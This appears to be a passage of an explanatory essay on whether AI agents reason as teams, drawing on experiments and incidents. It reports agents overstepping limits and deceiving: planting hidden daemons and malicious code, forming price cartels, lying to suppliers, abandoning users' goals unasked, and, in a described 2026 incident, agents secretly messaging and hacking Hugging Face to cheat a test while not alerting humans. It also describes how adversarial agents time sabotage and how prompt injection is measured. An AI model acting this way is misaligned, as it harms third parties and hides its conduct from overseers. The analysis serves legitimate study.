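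In the episodes that recovered, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They left messages for one another in the shared files, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote "My peers have behaved with integrity" and "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

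Anthropic suggests that an agent has to consider what the others are trying to do and how they will react, and to know when to stop and defer to a human. Both abilities would help a team reasoner, who cannot look for the best joint plan until she knows that there are other members and what they want. The three instructions gave the agents no common goal, since at most one agent could succeed. The agents had to find an unstated one, such as keeping the program working or letting its owners choose.

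An individual reasoner would also want to end a fight that nobody was winning, so a truce doesn't prove team reasoning. The best evidence comes from several episodes in which Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent had a selfish reason to propose the contest. It expected to win, and it looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents had no such reason to accept defeat, but they handed over the codebase even though restarting the fight might still have served their original instructions. That looks more like Gilbert's joint commitment, in which people who have agreed to a plan are obliged to follow it, although the agents may also have thought they would lose a second fight. The Go and TypeScript agents also gave up what their users had asked for without consulting them.

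All three agents in each episode were copies of the same model, which may have helped them understand one another. The experiment does not show whether Mythos 5 would reach a truce with a different model, or with one that kept fighting.

Training agents to stand up for themselves could make such conflicts worse. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson notes that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition when Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic blamed this training and business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. Anderson concludes that developers have to find a balance between agents that others can exploit and agents that escalate every conflict.

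### People who exploit cooperative machines

Some of the free riders that AI agents meet will be human. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported nine experiments in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma and other games with either a person or an AI system. The players expected the AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but they cooperated with it less and took advantage of it more.

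Distrust cannot explain this, since the players did not expect the machine to defect. Many apparently saw its cooperation as an opportunity to exploit it. They may not have thought of themselves and the machine as a team, or that a machine's payoff counts. An AI agent that cooperates unconditionally is therefore at risk of exploitation even by people who would treat a human partner fairly, and the loss may fall on whoever the agent works for.

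This tendency is not universal. Karpus and colleagues later compared Japan and the United States and found that Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

People may also behave better when machines act for them than when they play against machines. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who delegated their choices in the collective-risk game to artificial agents reached the target more often.

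## What happens when one of the agents is an adversary?

A free rider has a stake in the group because it depends on what the others produce. In GovSim, for example, a greedy agent that empties the lake would have caught more over the year if it had let the fish recover. An adversary has no such reason to hold back. It can time its sabotage to do the most harm, and it can mislead the others about the task or about one another.

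### Choosing the moment

The earlier calculations with ω assumed that each member fails with a fixed probability, whatever the others do. An adversary can instead choose when to fail based on what the others have done. Take the project that needs eight of its ten members, each of whom contributes with probability 0.9. Suppose the tenth member is an adversary who can see how many of the other nine have contributed before she acts. If eight or nine have contributed, the project succeeds without her, and if six or fewer have, it fails even with her, so in these cases she contributes, which improves her record. She withholds only when exactly seven have contributed, because the outcome then depends on her.

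| The tenth member | How often the tenth member contributes | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Is like the other nine | 90% | 93% |
| Fails at random, as often as the adversary withholds | 83% | 92% |
| Is an adversary who withholds only when it matters | 83% | 77% |
| Never contributes | 0% | 77% |

The adversary does as much damage as someone who never contributes, but she withholds only three or four times in twenty projects, while a loyal member withholds twice. A circumspect team reasoner who judged her by her record would expect the project to succeed 92% of the time. Planning as if she will never contribute would be safer. Even then, the project is worth attempting, but only because it can succeed without two of its members.

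An adversary can also use a good record to draw the group into a riskier plan. In the project that needs all ten members, the others play safe if they know one member is a free rider, and everyone gets 1. An adversary might first contribute to several smaller projects, until the others judge the large one worth trying. If she then plays safe, the nine contributors get nothing and the group's average falls to 0.1.

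The adversary can also do harm by changing what the others believe. Her promises can give them false assurance, and she can undermine the assurance they rightly have in one another. If she makes a loyal member's work look like sabotage, mutually assured team reasoners may stop cooperating with him. Agents in Anthropic's conflict over one codebase did something similar when they planted malicious code that seemed to come from a rival. Finally, she can lie about the task itself, so that team reasoners who trust one another and share a goal work together on the wrong plan.

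### One informant who lies

In August 2026, Anthropic tested how well agents cope with this last kind of deception. In each episode, one agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a situation it could not observe, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts sent it reports, such as a route's speed. Each scout saw only part of the situation, but the parts overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the agent that any of the scouts might be unreliable.

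Anthropic compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. The first, "trust everyone", averages all the reports and ignores the contradictions. The second, "learn who lies", discards the liar's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts identify the liar.

Agents chose worse routes as the scout lied more often. When the scout lied often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Newer models generally scored closer to an ideal listener who knew which scout was lying, and Anthropic found the same ordering in four scenarios.

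A real adversary would be harder to catch than this scout, which lied at a fixed rate and did not react to the listener. An adversary that knew which facts only it could see could lie about those and tell the truth about everything else, so no other report would contradict it. Two adversaries could even discredit an honest scout by agreeing on a false story, if the listener's rule is to distrust anyone whom two others contradict. Mythos 5's 85% therefore probably overstates how well it would do against an opponent that plans.

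### When the lone voice is right

An agent could protect itself from a single liar by always siding with the majority, but it would then fail in Anthropic's test of groups choosing between two options, where the right choice depended on facts only one member knew. Groups running on Mythos 5 usually chose correctly, and groups running on other models usually did not.

It can be hard for a group to tell an honest member with a decisive fact from an adversary who has made one up. Suppose that honest members hold such a fact 10% of the time, while an adversary always claims to have one. Suppose also that the group cannot check these claims, and that believing a false one does as much harm as ignoring a true one. If 5% of members are adversaries, about 66% of the claims are honest, and the group should believe them. If 10% are adversaries, only 47% of the claims are honest, and the group should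 ignore them.

The two policies break even when one member in eleven is an adversary. If honest members held a decisive fact only 1% of the time, the break-even point would be about one in a hundred. When lone voices are rarely right, even a small risk of adversaries can therefore justify ignoring them. But the group then ignores honest lone voices too, so an adversary does some of her damage before she lies.

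Anthropic concludes from its two tests that making agents more sceptical across the board would help them against the lying scout but hurt them when one member knows better than the rest. People handle this by making trust depend on the circumstances. Courts, for example, discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness. People who lie also risk losing a reputation that took years to build, whereas most agents have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them.

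Mythos 5 did well on both tests, however, so the trade-off is not absolute. An agent that tells true claims from false ones more accurately will do better at both without becoming more trusting or more suspicious overall. Anthropic also reports that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong. In its view, the models lack a disposition to act on this knowledge without prompting.

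### One faulty agent in a working team

Teams of agents face a related problem when one member does bad work and hides it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six systems of two to five agents. The systems wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged the quality of texts. In some runs, they rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would do its usual job but slip in errors the others were unlikely to notice. In others, they left the instructions unchanged and inserted errors into the agent's messages. The other agents did not know that anything was wrong.

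| Structure | How the agents work together | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Some agents discuss the task, and another directs or judges them | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The share of faulty agents does not explain this ranking. One of the flat systems had only two agents, so half its agents were faulty, while the linear systems had three and five. Huang and colleagues think hierarchical systems did best because an agent at the top saw several answers to the same question and could discard a bad one. The ranking was the same for both language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both ways of introducing errors, but it rests on only two systems of each kind. The exact figures are less certain than the ranking, because the paper's conclusion reports larger losses for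 hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods.

In these hierarchical systems, the agent at the top was always loyal. Huang and colleagues also corrupted agents that assigned tasks to others, in one flat and one linear system. Scores on programming problems were lower when the corrupted agent assigned tasks than when it wrote the code (25.3 against 29.3 in the flat system, and 22.0 against 26.8 in the linear one). An agent whose role is to follow instructions has difficulty recognising when they are bad. An adversary who could choose a position would therefore probably aim for the top, where a hierarchy gives the least protection.

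Subtle errors did more damage than obvious ones. Code that ran but did the wrong thing hurt the systems more than code with syntax errors. When the researchers raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better, because the other agents noticed and asked for corrections. Inserting an error sometimes even improved the original work. For example, one pair of agents overlooked a mistake until the researchers added a more obvious one next to it, and then fixed both.

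An adversary would not give the group this kind of help, and it can also talk the others out of checking. In one example, agents found a bug in uncommented code but accepted the same code with a comment saying the bug had been fixed. Huang and colleagues also cite a study by Amayuelas and colleagues of debates between models, in which an adversary's success depended crucially on how persuasive it was.

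More capable models can make better saboteurs. Faulty agents running on GPT-3.5 sometimes lost track of their instructions to make errors and began to correct their errors when the other agents asked. Those running on GPT-4o kept to their instructions, and the average loss rose from 11.4 to 18.2 points. Both models are now old, and newer ones should be better at both hiding and finding errors, but we can't tell from this study which ability has improved more.

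Huang and colleagues then tried two repairs on the programming task. They told every agent it could challenge the others' work, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In one linear system, a faulty agent had reduced the share of problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two repairs together raised it to 75.0%. More discussion was not enough by itself, since conversations in the two-agent system that ended in wrong code lasted longer, on average, than those that ended in correct code.

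These faulty agents were only partly like adversaries. They hid their errors, but they did not wait for the right moment or adapt to the inspector, which was always honest. Without faults, the teams scored about five points higher on average than a single agent, but even one of these faulty agents could erase that advantage or make the team do worse than the single agent.

### The side effects of hardening

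Developers can also train agents to resist exploitation, which is sometimes called hardening. The best-known example of its side effects comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It must find suppliers, negotiate with them by email and avoid the fraudulent ones. According to Futurism, rival agents in the Arena version run their own machines at the same location.

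Anderson links such training to the lying and cartels in the Arena. Anthropic's account is more cautious. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the training of the previous model, Opus 4.7, included some that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to" misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model did not misbehave in the same way, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

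| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2 | Maximum reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, with the training | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8, without it | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless upgrade to a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Weaker defences explain only part of the gap in the table, though. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine nearly empty, and at maximum effort it reasoned so much that it probably forgot more of what had happened earlier.

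The claim that the bad behaviour disappeared is also only partly true. Andon Labs found no lying by Opus 4.8 but did find price-fixing, although less than with earlier models. In one run, the agent agreed with its competitors to raise the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. When it turned down an unethical deal, it usually seemed worried about getting caught. An agent with that motive may behave well only while it expects to be punished for behaving badly.

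The training plausibly made Claude less honest, since Anthropic investigated its effects and acted on what it found. But comparing the two models cannot show how much of the change came from hardening, because Anthropic removed the business training at the same time and Opus 4.8 may differ from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had also deceived others in Vending-Bench. The simulation itself adds pressure. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's work, agents in one Arena test were told in their instructions that they would be shut down if they made too little profit.

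Later models further weaken the simple story. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return of the deception that had largely disappeared in Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had offered a lower price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a Vending-Bench record while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Either newer training brought the behaviour back, or the training that Anthropic removed was never its only cause.

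An agent can bargain well without lying. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and paying refunds, although it did join price cartels. Team reasoning does not justify lying either. Sugden's rule lets a member withhold cooperation from someone she has no reason to trust, and she can do that honestly.

Some kinds of resistance seem to have fewer side effects. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file, hoping that an agent will obey them. On one test of such attacks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5. In coding tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 7% to 0.6%. Opus 5 was also Anthropic's best-aligned model so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour. Ignoring a hidden instruction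 may be easier to teach safely than dealing with a swindler, because the agent only has to carry on with its task and gains nothing by deceiving anyone.

Anderson also worries that hardening could make agents more difficult for people to correct, because agents under pressure to resist exploitation may hold on to their current goal more tightly. Anthropic's audit might miss such problems because it covered few situations with several agents. Mythos 5 pointed out this gap when Anthropic asked it to review a draft of the Opus 5 assessment. It also noted internal reports that Opus 5, when directing other agents, could pass their claims to users without checking them. A single dishonest agent under its direction could then mislead the user as well.

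## When does acting as a group make AI agents behave worse?

A group can harm people outside it even when its members are all loyal to one another and none is an adversary. Members can't use team reasoning to determine whether the group includes everyone its actions affect, or whether its goal is good.

### Who counts as "we"?

Suppose several firms sell the same product, which costs them 10 a unit, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Demand falls steadily as the price rises, from 20 units at a price of 10 to none at 30.

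| Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

In a single round, each seller has reason to undercut the others until the price is close to 10. A team of sellers should instead agree on 20, which maximizes their joint profit. But a team that also includes the customers and wants the highest total benefit should choose 10, because a price of 20 costs the customers 150 and brings the sellers only 100. The two teams reason in the same way but choose different prices because they differ about who belongs to S, the group they are trying to benefit.

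Regan avoided this problem by making S include everyone. Sugden's condition of mutual benefit protects only members. Even if the customers were members, it might not help them much, because anyone who still buys at 20 gets more than zero, which is the most she could have guaranteed herself.

Some defences against free riders make the problem worse because they shrink the set of people whose losses agents take into account. Team reasoners can protect themselves by redefining the group to include only those they trust, and the parochial types that did so well in Wang and Wu's model care only about their own kind.

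### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

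Individual profit-seeking explains the agreement as well as the idea that the agents came to see the sellers as a team. Suppose three sellers charge 20 and share a profit of 100. A seller who slightly undercuts the others gets nearly 100 once, and then nothing if they cut their prices to 10 in response. If she expects the others to charge 20 as long as she does, she can expect to earn more by staying at 20 whenever more than three rounds remain. With eight sellers sharing the 100, more than eight rounds must remain.

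One could distinguish the two explanations by letting a seller offer a discount that the others could never discover. A seller reasoning individually would offer it, while one reasoning as a member of a team of sellers would not. Anthropic does not report such a test.

The matching prices are even weaker evidence. Competition also makes prices equal, though at a lower level, and Anthropic does not say how high the matched prices were. If they were well above the wholesale price, the agents may have been copying one another, or reacting the same way because they were similar. Customers would pay the high prices in either case, and a regulator who looked only for secret messages would miss a cartel that worked without them.

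### Organisations of well-behaved agents

The sellers had a selfish motive, but agents can also behave worse in a group when none of them gains from it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model in twelve scenarios where the most profitable course conflicted with ethical behaviour.

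In ten of the scenarios, a simulated consultancy had to write a business proposal. Shen and colleagues based these scenarios on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each involved conduct that a regulator had alleged to be unlawful. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other and produced one proposal. In the other two scenarios, a team of programmers built a system. One system recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

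Language models graded the proposals for business value, using a consulting competition's criteria, and for ethics, using criteria from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. For the software, Shen and colleagues measured results directly, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. They put every score on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's.

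| | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the consultancy's ethics score was lower by almost half the scale. In their summary of the study, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. A team proposed finding customers in poor neighbourhoods and offering them loans that refinanced automatically.

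Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the gap between teams and single agents in the consultancy scenarios. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, with average scores of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. Language models found a larger difference for the same proposals (0.42 against 0.85), so the automatic grades may exaggerate the effect.

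The gap also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in two of the three settings but stayed the same in the third, news recommendations. Shen and colleagues found a large gap with Sonnet 4 but no consistent one with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

Much of the bad behaviour came from a lack of team reasoning, which requires each member to consider the whole plan. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, completed them without asking what they were for. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics. In one of the software runs, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced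 algorithm but approved the strategy without comment.

The teams' treatment of dissenters looks more like team reasoning. When some agents objected or refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. Restricted team reasoners would work around a free rider in the same way. But a rule for working around members who won't do their part applies equally to free riders and to those who refuse on moral grounds.

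A group that works around objectors can be much less likely to refuse a request than its members are. Suppose each of eight agents would refuse a request half the time, independently of the others, and any one of them could write the proposal alone. All eight would then refuse only once in 256 requests. Copies of one model would probably refuse together more often than that, but the group would still be less cautious than any of its members.

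### "Peers doing it"

Researchers put the agents into groups in these experiments, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a group without permission. They were taking a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone, and most ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave each other messages. They divided up the work and began to describe themselves as a "swarm" or "collective". They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

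Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Many knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" (from a talk by OpenAI researchers, quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’*, 2026).

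Individual reasoning explains part of this. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, though they had no time to check its work closely. It found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. But agents posted what they found for everyone, so the messages were a public good, and a selfish individual reasoner could have read them and contributed nothing. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of such free riding.

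Some agents went further and ran experiments that could help the others but put their own tests at risk. One weighed the benefit to the team against its own remaining chances and concluded "Sacrifice rational". Another decided that the others already had enough evidence and that the risk to its own task was too high. Weighing gains and losses across the group is close to circumspect team reasoning, and is some of the best evidence so far that AI agents can reason as a team without being told to. However, many of the agents that volunteered thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have given up little.

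Other agents deferred to their peers. One noted that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as though it now had authorisation. A peer's message can assure a team reasoner that others will do their part, but peers have no authority to let it enter a third party's systems.

An agent that cites "peers doing it" could be expressing assurance that others will do their part, or it could be imitating them, but neither makes the plan a good one. The 700 participants also did not make 700 independent judgements that the attack was acceptable, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and many had read the same messages.

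The group's shared beliefs were also wrong. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks but believed the scoring system would check how they got them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Agents sometimes held each other back. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset and asked for consent or a veto, another vetoed the idea and the first dropped it. A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." But Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Most agents apparently took "we" to include the other agents but not OpenAI or Hugging Face.

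### Did the group make them worse?

OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication to training models to delegate tasks to other agents, called subagents, and to exchange information with them through an approved tool. It thinks some models generalised from this and learned to collaborate even without the tool. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Anderson reports that OpenAI also believes its subagent training played an important role in making agents defer to one another.

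OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because a subagent does well in training by doing what another agent asks. But it is hard to test from outside. Anderson points out that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs without permission. If Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way, their coordination fits OpenAI's explanation. If it does not, agents may learn to seek each other out simply because it helps them succeed.

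It is also unclear how much the group changed its members' behaviour. Agents mostly found the messages because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those that joined were not typical. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Without a comparison group of agents that were equally stuck but working alone, we can't tell how many would have attacked an outside company anyway. The group clearly made its members more capable, since they used each other's discoveries.

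Some evidence suggests that bad behaviour does not spread easily. According to Anderson's summary, Papadopoulos and colleagues found in 2026 that the risk of misaligned ideas spreading between agents was easy to mitigate for now. The small gaps with Opus 4.5 in two of Shen and colleagues' settings also suggest that better training of individual models can carry over to groups. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use, though this does not show whether they would still follow their peers.

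Anderson suggests that Papadopoulos and colleagues' result could instead reflect how hard it is to simulate the spread of ideas realistically. An idea researchers write for an experiment may be less persuasive than one that has already survived among hundreds of agents. The ideas that spread at OpenAI also offered stuck agents something they wanted, so a test using agents with solvable tasks could miss the danger.

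Anderson expects groups of this kind to become more dangerous, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so have more reason to recruit others. The 2026 incident only partly supports this. The agents sought each other out when they could not succeed alone, and some began to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. But their goal was not ambitious, since they were still trying to pass a test, despite all the damage they did.

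## What can keep a mixed group of agents cooperating?

An arrangement can keep a mixed group cooperating by making cooperation benefit each member individually, so that the group no longer needs team reasoning. It can instead give members reason to believe that the others will do their part, as Sugden's assurance condition requires, and some arrangements do both. Arrangements also differ in whether they protect the group from members who make mistakes, members who are selfish, and members who want it to fail.

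### Comparing four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements under which even selfish players can rationally cooperate. With *repetition*, the same players meet repeatedly. With *reputation*, players meet new partners each round but can see how those partners have behaved. A *mediator* chooses on behalf of players who delegate to it, and a *contract* makes players pay each other depending on what they do.

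The researchers tested these arrangements in four games. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the public goods game, each point a player contributes gives all three players half a point. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that number. Otherwise both get the lower number, but the player who named it gains an extra 2 and the other loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

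Six models played each other in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. In single rounds with no arrangement, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points, so the experiment shows how well the arrangements work on agents instructed to act selfishly.

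In the table below, 0% means the models earned what they would have if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned what they would have under full cooperation.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
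| Reputation (also the records of past partners) | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

These differences are surprising because Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support cooperation in theory. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each arrangement can make that outcome an equilibrium. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also requires the fuller records. The arrangements therefore make cooperation possible for individual reasoners, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four, so players may still have to coordinate on the better equilibrium, as in Hi-Lo.

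The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without repetition, a mediator or a contract, average earnings fell from 7% of the possible gain to 2%, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. With any one of these arrangements, average earnings rose to at least 99%. Selection can therefore favour cooperation if the arrangement rewards it. However, none of these six models was trying to make the others fail.

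### Repetition and reputation

In the repeated games, the models knew that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game would last five rounds on average. Suppose each Prisoner's Dilemma player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Their expected totals are as follows.

| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2: cooperate until betrayed | Player 2: always defect |
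|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate until betrayed** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **Player 1: always defect** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

An individual reasoner should cooperate until betrayed if she thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that her partner will do the same. In a single round, she should not cooperate, however confident she is in her partner. Repetition therefore makes assurance that a partner will cooperate useful even to selfish players, and each round of cooperation adds to that assurance.

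This protects a player well against selfish partners, since she loses only one point when betrayed. It works less well when players make mistakes, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good unless they use a more forgiving rule. An adversary can still wait for a good moment to defect, and the threat of lower payoffs afterwards may not deter her.

When partners changed every round, the models did much worse. Sugden's team reasoners look for evidence such as a record of past cooperation, but the models used this evidence poorly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, and defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

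The models did worse when they could see fuller records, which also showed how an agent's past counterparts had behaved. In principle, these records should help. If Ann defected against Bob, she may be a free rider, or she may have been punishing Bob for free riding, and only Bob's record can show which. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra information may have become clutter, and that the models had no way to agree on what a given history should mean. A reputation system with a shared rule for who is in good standing might therefore do better.

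### Mediators

A mediator follows a rule that all players know in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate their moves to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If her partner delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting herself. If her partner does not delegate, the mediator defects for her, so she gets the same as if she had defected herself. Delegating is therefore never worse for her than defecting, whatever her partner does.

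A mediator works like a treaty, which is also what Gold and Sugden compare mutual assurance to. In the project that needs all ten members, the mediator contributes only when all ten have delegated to it. If ω is 0.9, delegating raises the average payoff from 0.80 to about 1.35. Delegating is not a bad plan at any value of ω, because nobody contributes to a project that is going to fail.

A mediator also prevents an adversary from promising to contribute and then holding back, because it acts for her once she has delegated. She can still refuse to delegate, which stops any project that needs everyone, so a group that expects adversaries should choose a project that can succeed without some of its members. The group also has to protect the mediator, since an adversary who controlled it could betray everyone at once. A mediator cannot do each member's part of work such as programming, but it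 could hold the finished parts and release them only when enough have arrived.

In *CoopEval*, each model proposed a rule for the mediator, and the players voted on which one to use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the mediator was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed rules. The two versions of Gemini achieved over 85% of the possible gain on average. GPT-4o achieved 24%, partly because it often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly better. A mediator therefore does not fully protect a group from members who reason badly.

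### Contracts

Suppose the two players in this Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| With the contract | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the better choice, but a payment of 2 also fully compensates a cooperator whose partner defects. Neither player needs to trust the other or reason as a team, but both need to trust that someone will notice a defection and enforce the payment.

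The contract therefore handles selfish partners well and compensates for mistakes that others can see. It can also protect a cooperator from an adversary who is willing to pay for the damage, if the adversary has the money and the payment covers the damage. It doesn't protect against undetected sabotage, such as a subtle error in code.

An adversary can also interfere with the contract itself. In *CoopEval*, a contract took effect only if every player signed it, so a single refusal could block it. A player could also propose a contract that rewarded defectors at the cooperators' expense, so an agent that signs whatever the group votes for is easy to exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. This average is very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice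 under contracts.

Contracts did not do best in every game, though. Tewolde and colleagues also tested Stag Hunt, where joint cooperation gives each player a payoff of 5 and is an equilibrium even without an arrangement, but cooperating alone is risky.

| Stag Hunt | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No arrangement | 3.67 |
| Contract | 4.33 |
| Mediator | 4.71 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Reputation (also the records of past partners) | 4.89 |
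| Reputation (partner's record) | 4.96 |

Reputation ranked first in Stag Hunt but last in the other four games. This may be because players in Stag Hunt mainly need assurance that their partner will cooperate, which the partner's record can provide. In the other games, a player who is sure her partner will cooperate still gains by defecting in that round. The best arrangement therefore depends on whether members are tempted to defect or only doubt one another. Contracts may also have done worse in Stag Hunt because they gave the weaker models more to misunderstand.

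### Reading each other's code

Computer programs could get assurance in a way people cannot, by reading each other's code before they act. In a *program equilibrium*, two players each submit a program that can read the other player's program, and neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes a simple program called IsMeBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no other program can exploit them. But if someone adds a harmless comment to one copy, both defect.

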